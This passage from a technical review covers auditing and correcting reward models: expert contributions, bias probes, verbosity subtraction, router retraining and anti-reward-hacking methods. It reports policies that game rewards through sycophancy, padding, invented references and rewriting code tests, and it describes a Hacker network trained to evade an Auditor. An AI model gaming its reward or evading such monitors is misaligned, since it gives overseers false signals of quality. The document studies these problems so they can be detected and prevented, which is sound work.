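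Other experts may also cancel expert 10's preference for generic answers. Expert 3 favours "task-specific, step-by-step reasoning rather than generic exposition", and expert 8 favours tailored solutions over generic replies, so the full model might score generic answers lower even if expert 10 scores them higher.

Annotators may have liked these answers too. The average expert in the preference-700K models agreed with the annotators on 94.4% of the pairs where it contributed most. If expert 10 is typical, annotators usually chose the textbook-style answer. Either those answers were better, or the annotators had the same bias, in which case comparing the expert with their choices would not reveal the bias. Wang and colleagues warn that CoCo's descriptions may reflect biases in the preference data, but they did not investigate these three experts further.

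An auditor could start by removing expert 10 and counting the verdicts that change. Suppose 50 of 4,000 change, and the original verdict was wrong on 35 of them and right on 15. Removing the expert would then give the model 20 more correct verdicts, raising its accuracy by 0.5 percentage points. Because the annotators' choices may be biased, the auditor should also read the 50 pairs.

Next, the auditor could add an uninformative textbook-style introduction to some direct answers and score them again. In an invented example, expert 10's contribution rises by 0.4 but those of experts 3 and 8 fall by 0.5 in total, so the padding lowers the overall score by 0.1. The reward model therefore doesn't need correcting for expert 10's bias towards padding.

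### Probing for known biases

An auditor can also start from a list of common biases and test for each. The *reward-lens* library includes a few such tests, which compare the scores of a biased text and an unbiased one. Nadaf ran them on Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B and ArmoRM. The table gives the results as Cohen's d, the average difference divided by the standard deviation. Positive values mean the model scored the biased text higher on average.

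| Bias | Skywork | ArmoRM | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | −1.13 | −0.02 | 3 |
| Confidence | −2.08 | 2.40 | 2 |
| Formatting | −0.95 | 0.91 | 2 |
| Sycophancy | −5.82 | −11.92 | 2 |
| Repetition | Infinite | Infinite | 1 |

With so few pairs, these large values depend heavily on how similar the pairs' score differences happen to be. Differences of 0.9 and 1.1 average 1 and give a d of about 7, while differences of 0.5 and 1.5 also average 1 but give a d of about 1.4. A single pair has no variation, which is why some values are infinite. If the library calculates d from paired differences, a result from two pairs must exceed about 9 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Only ArmoRM's result for sycophancy does, and it still comes from only two pairs. Nadaf acknowledges the problem and recommends 10 to 30 times as many pairs.

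Another of his experiments gave conflicting evidence. He estimated a direction in Skywork's activations for each of several concepts, then measured how the score changed when he moved the activations along it. Moving one unit towards agreement raised the score by 1.00, towards verbosity by 0.91 and towards confidence by 0.77, yet in the bias tests Skywork seemed to penalise sycophancy, length and confidence. Moving towards hedging, nearly the opposite of confidence, also raised the score, by 0.71. The directions may therefore have something in common besides the concepts they are named after.

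Nadaf proposes correcting a reward model by subtracting an unwanted concept's direction from the reward head, and names agreement in Skywork as a candidate. If concept directions overlap, the edit would also remove part of what they share, and that part might be useful. He has not yet tried the edit or trained a policy on an edited model.

### Subtracting verbosity from the score

ArmoRM's length correction, mentioned earlier, targets a bias that its developers already knew about. The gate can only give objectives weights of zero or more, so the final score would have inherited their correlation with verbosity. Wang and colleagues therefore adjust each objective before the gate combines them:

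corrected scoreᵢ = scoreᵢ − λᵢ · verbosity score.

They choose each λᵢ so that the corrected score has zero correlation with the verbosity score on a reference dataset, UltraFeedback. With ordinary (Pearson) correlation, the solution would be

λᵢ = covariance(scoreᵢ, verbosity) / variance(verbosity),

which is the slope of a line fitted to the objective's scores against verbosity. The researchers used rank correlation instead, which has no such simple formula, but the idea is the same.

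Suppose λ for helpfulness is 0.5. Answer A has a helpfulness score of 0.8 and a verbosity score of 0.9, while answer B has 0.7 and 0.5. After correction, A gets 0.8 − 0.45 = 0.35 and B gets 0.7 − 0.25 = 0.45, so B now has the higher helpfulness score.

A correlation of zero across a whole dataset can hide biases that cancel out. The next table shows how much two invented objectives change, after correction, for each extra point of verbosity.

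| | Advice questions | Mathematics questions |
|---|---|---|
| Objective 1 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| Objective 2 | −0.1 | +0.1 |

If the dataset contains equal numbers of advice and mathematics questions, with similar verbosity, each objective's overall correlation with verbosity is zero. But if the gate relies on objective 1 for advice and objective 2 for mathematics, the final score rises with verbosity on every question. A developer would have to check the final score separately for each kind of question. An objective that favours medium-length answers over both short and long ones can also have zero correlation with verbosity.

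The correction subtracts the same amount for a given verbosity score, whether the extra text is useful detail or padding. It also depends on the reference data, so the correlation may return when a policy starts to write answers unlike those in the data. Correcting one bias may also lead a policy to exploit another, as when Lamparth and colleagues' length penalty made a policy overconfident.

ArmoRM's benchmark results do not show how well the correction works, because Wang and colleagues compare the complete model with other reward models. The method also works only if someone knows about the bias and the model has an expert that measures it.

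### Changing the mixture

If a mixture already contains experts with better preferences, a developer can give them more weight. The best evidence for this is the experiment described earlier, in which Wang and colleagues retrained only the router on 50 examples of a new preference. The sparse model gained 25.8 points on average, compared with 9.6 points without the penalties.

The largest gains came where the original model scored the wrong answers higher. For humour, accuracy rose from 29.8% to 80.6%, while for scientific rigour it rose only from 75.0% to 82.5%. Five examples raised accuracy by about 14 points on average, and gains levelled off at around 100 examples.

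The sparse model's advantage over other methods depends on the setting. With a different backbone, the sparse model reached 80.2% and the version without penalties reached 65.9%. But with models trained on LMArena, an ensemble of 20 reward models ended slightly ahead of the sparse model, at 80.0% against 79.2%.

ArmoRM gained only 0.6 points in the main test, despite its named experts. Its accuracy stayed the same on five of the seven preferences, so the procedure may have barely changed its gate. Its experts' scores differ only slightly, which may have made the training signal too weak.

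Wang and colleagues tested the method for personalisation rather than for repairing faults, but a developer could use it in the same way. To correct a preference for padding, they could collect 50 pairs in which the direct answer is better and retrain the router on them. This can work only if some expert prefers the direct answers. Since the weights are never negative and sum to 1, the reward gap is an average of the experts' score differences and must lie between the smallest and the largest:

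smallest differenceₖ ≤ gap ≤ largest differenceₖ.

If every expert scores the padded answer higher, no set of weights can make the model score the other answer higher. This also helps explain why near-identical experts adapt poorly.

The researchers then tested whether the change in the reward model carried over to a policy trained with it. They adapted the sparse model to creativity and, separately, to scientific rigour, and used each version to train a Llama model with 3 billion parameters for 1,000 steps. They used a language model to compare each policy's answers to 200 prompts with those of a policy trained with the unadapted reward model.

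| Target | Measure | Adapted wins | Unadapted wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | Creativity | 53.0% | 45.5% |
| Creativity | Overall quality | 52.5% | 45.5% |
| Scientific rigour | Scientific rigour | 52.0% | 44.5% |
| Scientific rigour | Overall quality | 52.5% | 45.0% |

All four results favour the adapted reward model, but the evidence is weak. For creativity, the result was 106 wins (53.0%) against 91 (45.5%). If the two policies were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur about three times in ten. Adaptation had already improved the reward model for the two preferences tested, so other preferences might transfer less well.

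Wang and colleagues warn that adapting to individual preferences could bypass safety constraints or reinforce harmful behaviour and addictive use. The 50 examples meant to teach a router to favour direct answers could instead teach it to favour answering dangerous requests. In the CoCo model, expert 5 favours "detailed, structured explanations rather than refusals or deflections". Giving it more weight might reduce needless refusals, but could also reward compliance when a model should refuse. A developer who changes the router should therefore retest it on safety pairs not used to adapt it.

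### Using a reward model's internals during policy training

Several recent studies use internal activations to reduce reward hacking while a policy is training. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trains two networks against a frozen reward model. The Hacker is a policy that learns to get high scores without being caught. The Auditor uses the reward model's last internal representation to estimate the probability that a response is genuine.

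The Auditor needs examples of genuine and exploitative responses. The genuine ones are those that annotators preferred. The researchers treat a Hacker response as exploitative if it scores higher than the preferred response but its representation differs from the rejected response's in an unusual direction, unlike the preferred response's. This test is reasonable, though it could also flag a response that is better in an unfamiliar way.

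They then freeze the Auditor and train a new policy on

adjusted reward = reward · (probability genuine)^γ,

where γ controls how strongly suspicion reduces the reward. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B. For comparison, the researchers also retrained the reward model on the Hacker's responses instead of using the Auditor.

| | Before RLHF | Standard RLHF | Retrained reward model | Auditor |
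|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy rate | 34.1% | 67.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Helpfulness in the sycophancy test | 44.8 | 79.2 | 70.4 | 78.6 |
| Answer length (tokens) | 142 | 341 | 184 | 157 |
| Cheating on code tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 32.3% | 18.4% |
| Hidden code tests passed | 31.6% | 37.1% | 36.8% | 38.4% |

Retraining on the Hacker's responses achieved nearly four fifths of the reduction in sycophancy, so finding the exploits accounted for much of the benefit. But it lowered helpfulness by about 9 points, whereas the Auditor barely lowered it. The Auditor was also better at preventing cheating on code.

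Because rewards have no fixed zero point and can be negative, the formula can raise the reward of a suspicious response instead of lowering it. If such a response has a reward of −2 and a 10% probability of being genuine, then with γ = 1 its adjusted reward is −0.2. A response with a reward of −1 that the Auditor considers certainly genuine stays at −1 and ranks below it. The method therefore needs a scale on which the rewards it is meant to reduce are positive.

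In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model called InfoRM to discard information that does not help predict preferences. Across four language models and 15 datasets, they found that reward-hacked responses lay unusually far from the starting model's responses in InfoRM's internal representation. They penalised this distance during policy training and tracked the share of outliers so that developers could stop training when it rose. In their tests, with GPT-4 as the judge, InfoRM produced better policies than a standard reward model, and the penalty improved them further.

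Beigi and colleagues compared their method with an earlier version of InfoRM that lacked this penalty. On Llama-3.1-8B, the earlier InfoRM reduced the sycophancy rate from 67.6% to 43.7%, but helpfulness fell from 79.2 to 65.2. Independent results would be useful, since these researchers were testing a competitor to their own method.

*IR³* (2026) comes closer to splitting a reward into contributions. It divides an estimated reward into a clean part and a part due to hacking, and proposes four ways to retrain the policy. These include optimising only the clean part, subtracting a penalty for the hacking part, and training on responses with a high clean reward and little hacking.

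Sometimes there is no learned reward model to inspect. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), the reward comes from running programs, and a model can cheat by rewriting the tests. The researchers use hidden states to measure how strongly a response reflects a shortcut, then reduce that response's influence on training. They report that this method suppressed cheating more robustly than changing the activations while the model generates text.

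None of these studies uses the contributions of a reward model's experts, and neither does the work described earlier that used SAE features to correct reward models. The Auditor and InfoRM's distance measure can flag a response without identifying what is wrong with it, whereas an expert's description might suggest what to correct.

A developer could borrow the idea of a clean reward and leave out the experts they distrust:

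clean reward = r(x, y) − Σ weightₖ(x) · scoreₖ(x, y), summed over the distrusted experts.

The experts' arbitrary zero points aren't a problem here, because they shift the clean reward by the same amount for every response to a prompt. But the correction would also remove anything useful the expert had learned. To find out whether the correction helps, someone would have to train policies with and without it.

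### When the policy's responses change

CoCo's descriptions come from existing preference pairs, so they can miss what an expert rewards in the responses a policy generates during training, which may differ greatly from those pairs. The outliers that Miao and colleagues found are evidence that reward hacking involves such a shift in responses.

One CoCo expert for Reddit data gives higher rewards to cooking answers that refer to authoritative sources. Most of those sources may have been real in the original data, but if the expert rewards anything that looks like a reference, a policy could earn the same reward by inventing books and links. The expert's description would still sound accurate even though the preference had become harmful.

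Unlike the descriptions, the experts' contributions remain exact for any new response. If the reference is the starting model's answer to the same prompt, a developer can calculate how much each expert contributed to the increase in reward.

Suppose the average reward has risen by 1.2 and expert 10 accounts for 0.9 of the increase. The developer could collect the prompts on which the expert's contribution grew most, compare the old and new answers, and write a new description of the expert. If the new answers contain long textbook introductions that nobody asked for, the developer has found the fault in text the policy produces. This follows Lamparth and colleagues' advice to examine a policy's own responses.

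Nadaf has proposed running similar checks automatically while a reward model is training and raising an alarm when a bias appears, but has not yet tested this. Using such a check as a penalty is riskier than using it as an alarm, because training then rewards the policy for finding responses that get past the check. Beigi and colleagues prepare the Auditor for this by training it against the Hacker, but they freeze it during the final policy training, so it cannot learn from exploits the Hacker missed.
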